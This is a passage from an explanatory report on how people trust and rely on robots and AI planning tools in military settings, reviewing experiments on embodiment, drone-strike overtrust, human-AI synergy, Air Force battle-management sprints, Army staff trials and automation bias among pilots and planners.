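Webb and Hunt suspect that the loss of trust damaged coordination, and that moving in step can also build trust. A correlation among 22 people can't show which of these happened. Webb and Hunt still propose that each robot estimate during a mission how much its human partners trust it, and lower the estimate if they give it fewer tasks, override it more often or keep further away. The robot could then explain its actions or hand over more control. The scheme is still an outline, and its signals need testing in real operations.

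Only some of these signals have counterparts in desk work. Distance and synchronised movement are no use because planning software has no body. But the software could record how often officers edit its drafts, which sources they open and how quickly they accept a figure. Eye tracking, which Webb and Hunt also discuss, would work on someone reading a screen. Records like these would measure reliance better than trust.

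Signals from the machine to the person are also harder to design. People can see when a rover has stalled. A language model can write equally fluent paragraphs about a port it has good data on and a port it has no data on, so designers have to find a way to display the difference. Konaev and colleagues note that most military systems in service, including robots, have few humanlike features. That makes the design of displays especially important for trust.

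### Does a body make a machine more persuasive?

People often treat a robot in the room differently from one on a screen. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), participants moved books with help from a humanoid robot that was either present or on live video. They greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but when it was present they gave it more personal space and were more likely to carry out an unusual request. Li surveyed 33 experiments in *The benefit of being physically present* and found that robots were generally more persuasive and better liked in person than on a screen. Li assessed the direction of the effects, so the survey is better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

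Trust in robots and trust in software may also develop differently. A 2020 review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley distinguished physical robots, virtual agents with an identity on a screen, and embedded AI, which works inside other software without a separate identity. It found that trust in robots tends to start low and grow with experience, while trust in virtual and embedded AI tends to start high and fall. Konaev and colleagues attribute the fall to high expectations. When the software makes a mistake, disappointment can lead people to rate it as less reliable than it is. People might therefore trust an AI planner too much at first and too little after they see it make a mistake.

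A Japanese online experiment fits part of this pattern. Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, recruited 258 people to do sums or identify facial expressions after seeing answers from a partner presented as an AI, a human or a social robot. The partner's answers were all correct for the first 12 problems, all wrong for the next 12 and all correct for the last 12. During the first 12 problems, people trusted the AI more than the human, and their trust in the AI fell more sharply once the errors began. Trust ratings for the robot lay in between, although the researchers reported no significant difference between the robot and either of the others. Participants saw only a picture of the robot, so the experiment can't show how much they would have trusted a physical one.

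How well a machine works probably affects trust more than what it looks like. A 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that, of the factors studied, a robot's performance had the strongest link with people's trust in it. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), cites that work among studies that connect trust with a machine's reliability, its apparent capabilities and the difficulty of the task. All of these factors apply to an AI planner as much as to a robot.

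#### The drone experiments

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether a body makes a machine's advice more persuasive, and found no sign that it does. The researchers ran a simulated drone mission with 135 university students. In each of 12 rounds, a student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said whether it showed enemies or civilians and rated their confidence in the answer. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, the student answered again, and then the student chose whether to fire a missile. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

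For 66 students, the robot was a life-size machine with moving arms and an expressive face. The other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height. The robot could not analyse the pictures, so its opinions were no use to the students. It contradicted them in half the rounds regardless of who was right, though it had told them at the start that it could make mistakes.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed 58.3% of their identifications and went against their first identification in 61.9% of decisions about whether to fire. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Over the whole task, accuracy fell about half as much, because the robot agreed in the other rounds and students then almost always kept their answer.

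The robot also did harm by agreeing. Students who kept an answer after the robot agreed became 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Students were most likely to change their minds if they had been unsure at first or thought the robot was intelligent.

The physical robot had no more influence than the projection, even though students rated it slightly more intelligent. But the experiment was too small to show that the two were equally persuasive. Its 95% confidence interval is so wide that the physical robot's disagreement could have raised the odds of a reversal three times as much as the projection's did, or only a quarter as much.

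Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment used 423 American adults online and varied how human the machine seemed. One group saw the same animated humanoid, another saw a box-like device with cameras that spoke the same lines, and a third saw the device give its opinions silently in a text box. When the machine disagreed, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking device and 65.1% with the text box. The difference between the two talking versions and the text box was statistically significant but small. Across all three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after a disagreement, which is worse than guessing.

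The text-box result is the most relevant to planning software because it suggests that a machine can mislead people without a face or a conversational manner. But that version still had a pictured body and explained the task aloud before switching to text. Neither experiment tested advice from a plain document or a planning tool.

The experiments have other limits too. In the first one, both versions of the robot looked and talked like a person, and Holbrook and colleagues suspect this may have hidden any effect of physical presence. The participants were students and members of the public, not soldiers. The task was also very different from planning. Participants saw the evidence for less than a second and couldn't look at it again, whereas an officer who doubts an unloading time can phone the port. As in planning, though, nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so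 they had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing.

These results needn't conflict with Bainbridge's. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the unusual request in that study was to throw books in the trash. Physical presence could make a request harder to refuse without making an opinion about a photograph seem more accurate. Holbrook and colleagues propose that trust depends on how well a machine's features seem to suit the task, so a face and gestures might matter more in a negotiation than in recognising images. Estimating how long it takes to unload a division at a port is closer to recognising images than to negotiating. If they are right, a staff shouldn't expect its AI planner to be less persuasive just because it has no body.

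#### When people believe their partner is an AI

People may also behave differently depending on what they believe their partner is. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each member controlling one part of its movement. Ten teams had three newcomers to the task. In another 12 teams, two newcomers flew with "Alice", a human expert whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

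The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings, even though they had an expert. The gap was clear on the harder courses but not on the easy ones. The newcomers in these teams moved their controls more often, and the teams talked less. The researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases, so the belief that Alice was an AI may not be the only difference between them.

Coordination like this matters most when partners have to act at the same moment. An officer can read a draft schedule slowly and return to it later, so the loss of performance might not occur in planning. The drop in conversation is more worrying for a headquarters, because staff officers catch many problems by talking to each other. It would be worth testing whether they talk less when an AI planner joins the work.

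### One planner, many drones

The distinction between a robot and an AI planner no longer holds when the software plans for robots. Rebensky and colleagues point out that even a single drone is at once a physical object in the air, a symbol on its operator's screen, and a set of hidden programs that navigate and detect objects. People may rightly trust the drone to avoid a hill but not to identify an enemy.

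Barnes and colleagues describe IMPACT, a US military project in which a person and software planned how unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats would defend a coastal base. When something suspicious happened, such as an intruder appearing near the shore, the person in charge chose a general response, called a "play". The software then selected vehicles and sensors and calculated their routes. Other software monitored progress during the mission, and the person could adjust the plan or choose a different option.

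When an AI planner directs robots, a single planning mistake can affect all of them and take effect as fast as a robot's own mistake. Suppose the planner sends eight mine-hunting boats to last year's shipping channel. All eight are already searching the wrong place, but an operator watching any one of them would see nothing wrong because it is searching its assigned lane perfectly.

For this reason, the operator needs information about the plan as well as the vehicles. The Army laboratory's researchers divided that information into three levels: what the software is doing and plans to do, its reasons, and the outcomes it predicts. In a simplified simulation of IMPACT, participants chose between two plans in each of 24 scenarios. The software always recommended the same option, but other information supported that recommendation in only 63% of the scenarios. Participants accepted fewer bad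 recommendations and rejected fewer good ones when they saw the software's reasons as well as its planned actions.

In a follow-up experiment, showing people how uncertain the software was improved their decisions, especially their ability to reject a wrong recommendation, but did not significantly raise their trust in it. Asking officers whether they trust a planning tool may therefore be a poor way to judge whether it helps them make better decisions.

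The laboratory also studied a robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Information about the robot's reasons and predictions helped, but information about uncertainty had no clear benefit. The robot and planning experiments differed in the task as well as the machine, so the results don't establish that information about uncertainty matters for plans but not for robots. Barnes and colleagues say more research is needed to find out where displaying uncertainty helps.

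A planning tool can also show its users too much. In experiments, RoboLeader, a software agent that manages several vehicles for one person, suggested route changes for a convoy. Short explanations made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but unnecessary detail made their performance worse. A planning tool that attaches ten pages of reasoning to each schedule might also worsen the performance of a tired staff.

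The RoboLeader studies also found that experience with video games, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's own attention affected how well people worked with the agent. These help someone keep track of several vehicles at once, but checking a campaign plan probably depends more on knowledge of the subject, since the officer has to notice an impossible travel time or a missing task.

Rebensky and colleagues also list skills that apply to both kinds of work: understanding what the machine can and can't do, being willing to adapt, and knowing how often to check its work. Checking too rarely lets errors through, and checking too often uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. They took much of their list from research on human teams, so it is better treated as a starting point for training than as a proven set of requirements.

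### Is a planning aid a teammate or a tool?

Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the US military wanted intelligent machines to be "trusted partners" as well as tools, but that systems at the time were still largely tools. They defined trust to include confidence in a system's conclusions as well as in its ability to carry out tasks. By that definition, an AI planner could be a trusted partner without a body.

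Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, trace how decision support software has changed. From the 1970s to the 1990s, it mostly collected and presented information. In the 2000s, designers began building it to recommend decisions, and newer AI systems can also carry them out. People have typically supervised these systems by approving or vetoing their recommendations. An airport security agent does this when software compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph.

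The argument for treating software as a teammate starts with the risk that people who only approve its recommendations will become complacent or won't understand how the software reached them. Closer cooperation might also produce better results than either partner could alone. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2005 chess competition in which amateurs working with computers beat grandmasters and chess programs. That result is a weak basis for predicting what will happen in a headquarters, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and chess programs have improved greatly since then.

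Cohen and colleagues accept the warning from Shneiderman and other critics that the word "teammate" can mislead people. Humanlike interaction may encourage people to see software as a teammate, and evidence is mixed on whether seeing it this way improves a team's decisions. But Cohen and colleagues argue that many of the critics confuse how people perceive a machine with how the work gets done. Someone may say "please" to a program and still regard it as an object. Cohen and colleagues are interested in what they call "teamness", the extent to which people and software together produce a result that nobody can divide into separate contributions.

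By that measure, an officer and the AI planner are working as a team when the officer questions its unloading time, gets a revised schedule and then changes the order of the ships, even if the officer would call the software a tool.

In military planning, though, teamness can obscure where a figure came from. After six rounds of revision, nobody may remember whether the four-day unloading time came from the port authority, the officer or the software. This makes the figure harder to check and makes it less clear who answers for it. Konaev and colleagues note that the Pentagon's ethical principles call for AI systems with traceable data sources and methods. A staff would need similar records of its own work with the software, including earlier drafts and the source of each important figure. Calling the software a tool may remind officers to be careful, but it won't help them trace a number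 if they haven't kept those records.

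## Do staffs plan better with AI?

A staff with an AI planner might finish sooner, produce more courses of action in the same time, or produce plans that are more likely to work. It can gain one of these without the others. Suppose the staff planning the convoy takes a day to write three plans by hand, two of them sound, while software writes 30 in a minute, 15 of them sound. The software gives the staff more sound plans to choose from, but half of its plans are bad, compared with a third of those written by hand, and someone has to spend part of the saved day finding the bad ones.

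It is harder to establish whether the staff and the software do better together than either would alone. Researchers distinguish *human augmentation*, in which people with AI outperform people without it, from *human-AI synergy*, in which the combination outperforms both the people alone and the AI alone. Augmentation may be enough for a headquarters, since an officer has to approve the plan anyway. But officers' corrections may make the software's drafts worse, and a trial can't detect this unless it also scores the software alone.

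### What civilian experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. The paper compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, which puts the average person with AI at roughly the 74th percentile of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

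The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both, by an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by an effect size of 0.54. For example, in spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone managed 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, logistics officers who check a schedule for a port they know well should improve the software's work, while officers facing an unfamiliar problem may make a good draft worse.

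The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better on average, though the gain was small enough to be chance. Planning includes both creative work, such as writing courses of action and orders, and choosing one course of action. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work also involves a lot of routine filling in, which software does well, and writing a military order with a dozen annexes certainly involves a lot of it.

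The same team now runs a version of the analysis that updates itself. AI agents find new papers and extract the results, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each main stage. As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) draws its results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. A much smaller set of comparisons also scored the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

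Better models have therefore not produced synergy on average. Synergy becomes harder to achieve as the AI improves, because the AI outperforms the human on more tasks and the combination then has to beat a higher score. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models tested are older than those a headquarters could use today.

Human-AI combinations did better on both standards when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect from them. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as hypotheses to test, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results vary so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts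 how any one staff would do.

Conversation may partly explain the difference. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models from 2024. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with Llama raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o by an estimated 24. People improved even on questions the model could not answer by itself, and people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

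Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to another 1,621 people, some of whom saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked without it. A staff officer who argues with the software over an unloading time is closer to the people who could reply to the AI. A commander who sees the result on a slide is closer to those who could not, except that the commander can question the officer. The size of these effects may not carry over to planning, because a plan, unlike a quiz question, has no single right answer.

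In medicine, people and AI have achieved synergy without much dialogue. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because they made different errors that cancelled out. A staff could use this method by asking several officers and several models to estimate an unloading time separately. It can't merge whole plans this way, because averaging a northern and a southern convoy route might send the ships through a minefield between them.

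### The Air Force's sprints

The best-known figures on AI and military planning come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Programmers from several companies and one military team had about two weeks to build software for a single step of battle management. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, then worked on simulated problems.

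In the April sprint, US and Canadian battle managers had to decide what could be done about something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They handled one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the work, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the software also generated about three times as many invalid solutions. Everyone worked without the software first, so practice may explain part of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold drop in decision time.

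In the next sprint, that summer, software matched weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, it took less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, 90 of the 300 options for a problem would be invalid, and an officer who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to check all 300.

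In September 2025, days after the official account appeared, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans would not have worked. According to his figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, some 400 times the rate. But the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather. The weapon and the target in such a plan both exist, so an officer can find the fault only by knowing the sensor's limits and checking the forecast. Claude said that two weeks was not enough time to build in enough checks.

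His account and the official one can both be right if the battle managers also made many mistakes. The results of the third sprint suggest that they did.

### Where the 97% came from

In September 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action. For a bomber attack, that meant choosing the approach and adding the refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming it would need. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard. The U.S. Air Force published these results on 5 January 2026.

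Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project by then, added several cautions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but they had to protect a disabled navy ship that was adrift and investigate a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had one hour, and the organisers kept them under pressure throughout.

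The data were also unfamiliar, because real weapons data are classified and everyone had to work with unclassified approximations. These came in a briefing package of about 20 pages that included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best software retained all of it. But the company behind the 97% tool had prepared the package for its software by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages. The comparison between 19 minutes and less than one excludes this work. A headquarters in a crisis constantly receives new reports in whatever format the sender uses, so it would have to repeat the preparation or find a reliable way to automate it.

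Some of these conditions are fair, because staffs at war do face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and software that stores the range of every missile has a real advantage. But the 48% comes from people working outside their field, so it is a poor estimate of how often an experienced crew's plans would fail.

Six companies and a military team built tools for the sprint, and the Air Force compared the best tool's 97% with the typical human result of 48%. The best crew might also have done much better than 48%. The published accounts don't include the other tools' scores or the number of options judged, so readers can't tell how much better the best tool did than the others or how much of its lead was luck.

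Weather was another weak point because the simulation could not fully represent it, so people announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output that a model presents as fact. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the error Claude described, because that error came from ignoring the clouds, not from inventing a weapon.

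A viable option is also only one that could work. It may still use four tankers where two would do, or expose a bomber for little gain. The figures compare the software's options with people's, and the Air Force published no score for options developed by people and software together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, said some of the software's output was "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. It is not known whether the crews' changes would have improved the plans from the tool that scored 97%. In the civilian experiments, people tended to worsen the AI's results in this situation, where the AI was stronger and the people lacked the skill the task required. But an officer may be able to recognise a bad plan without being able to write a good one in 19 minutes.

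Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. In November 2025, another Air Force event tested software closer to deployment. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* describes how crews had to replan missions as the weather changed, air bases closed and weapons ran short. Officials reported that the tools helped crews work faster, but they gave no comparison of plans made with and without AI.

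In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for the three steps from the earlier sprints. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and a week later could complete five or six with the software. The team had also practiced for that week, while the developers improved the tools based on the crews' comments. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said early data pointed to much faster decisions but the analysis was still under way.

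The U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, by Henley, dates another sprint to July 2026 but gives no performance figures for it. It quotes Ohlund on a shift towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are more like the problems an operational headquarters faces, but they will be harder to score.

### Fourteen students against two

The US Army's Command and General Staff College tested AI on mission analysis. Thad Weist, an instructor, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, described the trial in Small Wars Journal in April 2026. Fourteen students did the analysis by the usual method, with minimal help from AI. Two other students built AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir data platform. One agent used the order, doctrine and the commander's guidance to list tasks, assumptions, constraints and risks. Another covered the enemy and terrain. A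 third merged the results into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth turned everything into a briefing.

The 14 students took about five hours, although the times listed for analysis, slides and rehearsals add up to five and a half. Weist and Kepley took two hours, including one to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the students spent about 70 person-hours and the pair spent four. But Weist and Kepley consider a human check of the output essential, and their two hours include no separate time for one.

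The AI briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The agents could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but not draw them on a map, which lowered the rating for the section on enemy and terrain to 30%.

On this scale, 100% means an exact match with the students' work, so it measures resemblance rather than quality. Weist and Kepley thought that the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but the scale can't measure any improvement on their work. The rating also wouldn't fall if both teams had missed the same implied task. The AI briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the instructions to the agents had gaps. These omissions are more worrying than the missing maps because a commander can easily see that a slide has no map, but might not notice that nobody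 has considered what happens if the escorts arrive late.

Weist and Kepley also concluded that an agent could stand in for missing intelligence expertise. Their trial provides little support for this, because they did not compare staffs with and without an intelligence specialist, and the intelligence section was the one that scored 30%.

The researchers ran the trial only once and scored it themselves. CADET's developers, by contrast, hid from the judges whether a person or a program wrote each plan. The AI team had only two students, so the result may also depend heavily on who they were. Another pair might have taken four hours or left out more than the risks. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who solve problems best alone aren't always the best at working with AI, and that people who are good at judging what information the AI has tend to do better with it.

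The agents ran on equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their instructions. Both models date from 2025 and current ones are stronger, so a new trial might well produce a better briefing, but not necessarily a better-prepared staff. Fourteen officers who have argued over an order for five hours understand the problem and can adjust the plan if a port closes. The trial did not examine whether the two students understood it as well as that.

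### The brigade's 23 hours

The three captains of the 101st Airborne brigade, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that their staff at Fort Polk produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each and still left two-thirds of the planning time to subordinate units. The staff sent its battalions early notice, called a warning order, within an hour of receiving the mission so that they could start preparing.

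The captains write that this pace was well beyond what most brigades achieve, but they give no times for other brigades or for their own staff without AI. One of the three captains was the brigade's innovation officer, and a staff with such an officer and a clear plan for using new tools may be faster than most even without AI. The officers built the courses of action by hand, so the 23 hours are evidence about using AI to read and draft orders, but not about using it to propose plans.

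Besides the wrong names and travel times, the section chiefs caught inverted phase lines, which commanders use to coordinate an advance. A battalion that halts at the wrong line may end up in its own side's artillery fire. The captains warn that any of these errors in a published order could have caused troops to fire on each other or miss a link-up.

They credit the section chiefs' training and discipline for catching the errors, which is plausible, but they don't report how many errors there were or how long the checking took. They also couldn't list the errors that everybody missed. Tired officers make mistakes when they write orders by hand, too. Without a count of those mistakes, it is impossible to tell whether the software made the brigade's orders less accurate or only changed the kind of mistake in them.

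The captains most valued the extra time to think, which may be the best argument for using AI in this way. However, they don't provide a measure of whether the plans improved, and a staff can spend the saved time on longer briefings instead of thinking.

### What this means for a theatre staff

The time savings are the most convincing result of the military trials. They appear across different tools, tasks and services, and are large enough that the faults of any single trial are unlikely to explain them all. However, the savings were in drafting and searching for options, and none of the trials reports how long it took to check the software's work.

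There is much less evidence that the plans are better. It comes mostly from the DASH sprint with the 97% result, where conditions favoured the software. No trial published quality scores for all three of people alone, software alone and the two together, so none can show that the combination plans better than either alone.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from theatre headquarters. Thunderforge is meant to help them with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). The claim that it makes planning 36% faster rests on publicity for its vendor, Scale AI. The company's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the figure to strategic and operational planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), in a notice about a Scale AI eBook, limits it to mission analysis and credits tests by an unnamed research organisation. If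 mission analysis takes a quarter of the planning time, finishing it in 36% less time shortens the whole process by only 9%.

Faster drafting may also help less at this level. Saving three hours helps a brigade with one day to plan a great deal, but a theatre staff planning a convoy may have weeks, and much of the delay comes from waiting for an ally to open a port or a ministry to approve overflights. Such a staff might gain more from testing its plans against a wider range of events. According to *Media Monitor*, AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, while specialist programmers take weeks. If that holds up in practice, the staff could test its plan against a closed port, a late escort or a mined channel before the ships sail. The benefit would depend on how well the simulation represents those events.

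The trials barely covered strategy. No participant had to advise a government on whether sending a division to an ally would deter the enemy or provoke an attack before the division arrived.

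## When do planners follow bad machine advice?

The brigade staff at Fort Polk could count only the software errors that someone noticed. In an experiment, researchers can decide beforehand when the machine will be wrong and then count how many people follow its advice.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, software routes a convoy through a strait that an ally closed last week, and the planner copies the route into the order. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the software might list the risks to the convoy but leave out mines, and the planner doesn't add them.

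*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes automation bias as a habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own search for information. The habit makes sense when the machine is usually right, so a more accurate machine can strengthen it. The paper cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a planning tool gets ten estimates in 100 wrong and the staff catches eight of them. A better version gets only four wrong, but the staff has almost stopped checking and catches one, so three errors reach the order instead of two.

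Omissions are harder to catch than wrong figures because an officer can't check a risk that nobody wrote down. If a list of risks leaves out mines, someone has to think of them unprompted, and a long, tidy list of other risks makes that less likely.

Anchoring can affect even people who check carefully. When the machine drafts first, the staff may spend hours repairing its plan, and an alternative that hasn't had the same work looks worse by comparison. The best evidence for this comes from airline pilots.

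### Thirty pilots and four storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours in commercial aircraft, four problems in which bad weather lay across a planned route. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning program. In the first, the pilot drew a new route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third did all this and also proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared. Every pilot had access to the same weather data.

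The program was a conventional route optimiser that treated weather forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, it therefore proposed a poor route, which ran east between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically.

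Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design led "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is accurate, but it compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten, so the difference could easily be chance.

A flight from the Portland area to the Chicago area provides stronger evidence. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms. Of the 20 whose program could suggest a route, 18 took its exact path, which turned back towards the destination close to the storm. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes did the same, and six stayed further north. All these routes were reasonable, but the suggestion had clearly changed what experienced pilots chose.

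The pilots thought aloud as they worked, which helped Layton and colleagues explain the difference. Pilots who drew their own route had to build it one leg at a time. At the edge of the storm, they zoomed in to choose the next leg, saw how close the direct turn would take them to it, and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route usually looked at it on a national map. They accepted it because the fuel and arrival time were good and the line avoided the storm. They could have seen the same danger, but their task didn't require them to look for it, so Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

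On the flight to San Antonio, nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions explored different ways around the weather in detail, compared with five of the ten who drew their own routes. Several of those given suggestions plotted a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the computer's eastern route because they had no other plan left, without asking how uncertain the forecast was there. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. A planning staff could make the same mistake if it rejects a second port because of one known fault and returns to the software's first choice without examining it as closely.

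Pilots who drew their own routes made other mistakes. In another problem, four of the ten went south around a storm and into headwinds, compared with one of the other 20. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the drawing group had never looked at the winds. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route. The only pilot who chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion picked each leg separately and never compared the whole route with an alternative.

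Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of flying experience. The researchers had not foreseen the effect on the Portland flight, and they admitted that, like the pilots who received suggestions, they had not thought enough about errors in the forecast.

The pilots who drew their own routes never saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether drafting a plan first protects people from bad machine advice they see later. In the small Weasel trial, drafting first did not seem to help.

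A follow-up added 27 airline dispatchers, whose work planning flights from the ground is closer to that of a military staff. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people understand a situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. If so, asking officers to compare three courses of action may come too late, because the machine's draft has already influenced what they think the problem is.

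### Which missile to redirect

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect to a new target in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to use. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets that showed how much time remained to redirect each missile. In one of two trials, the table also ranked the three possible missiles with shaded circles. For half the students, that trial included intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its top choice wrong.

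The recommendations made students faster, whether or not the top choice was right, but did not significantly change their accuracy overall. Students made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the students who received wrong recommendations also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so their problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain say their test doesn't establish cause and effect. They still removed the recommendations from their next prototype, which would list the missiles that could reach the target and leave the choice to the operator.

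This kind of mistake could easily happen in a headquarters. The algorithm weighed flight time, loitering time and priorities correctly, but it could not use a late intelligence report. A theatre staff often knows things that are not in its software's data, such as a private warning from an ally that a port is about to close.

### "The machine said it was okay"

Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

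On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI. As soon as the team was allowed to use it, they asked Donovan, an AI tool, for a solution. Its plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the team worked from it for about thirty minutes before noticing the fault. Even then, one member defended it: "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

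The half-hour the team spent on the bad plan and the officer's remark defending it may have different causes. A first draft can anchor a team's thinking and keep it working on a bad plan, whoever wrote the draft. The remark is closer to automation bias, because the officer treated the machine's approval as evidence against a fault the team had already found.

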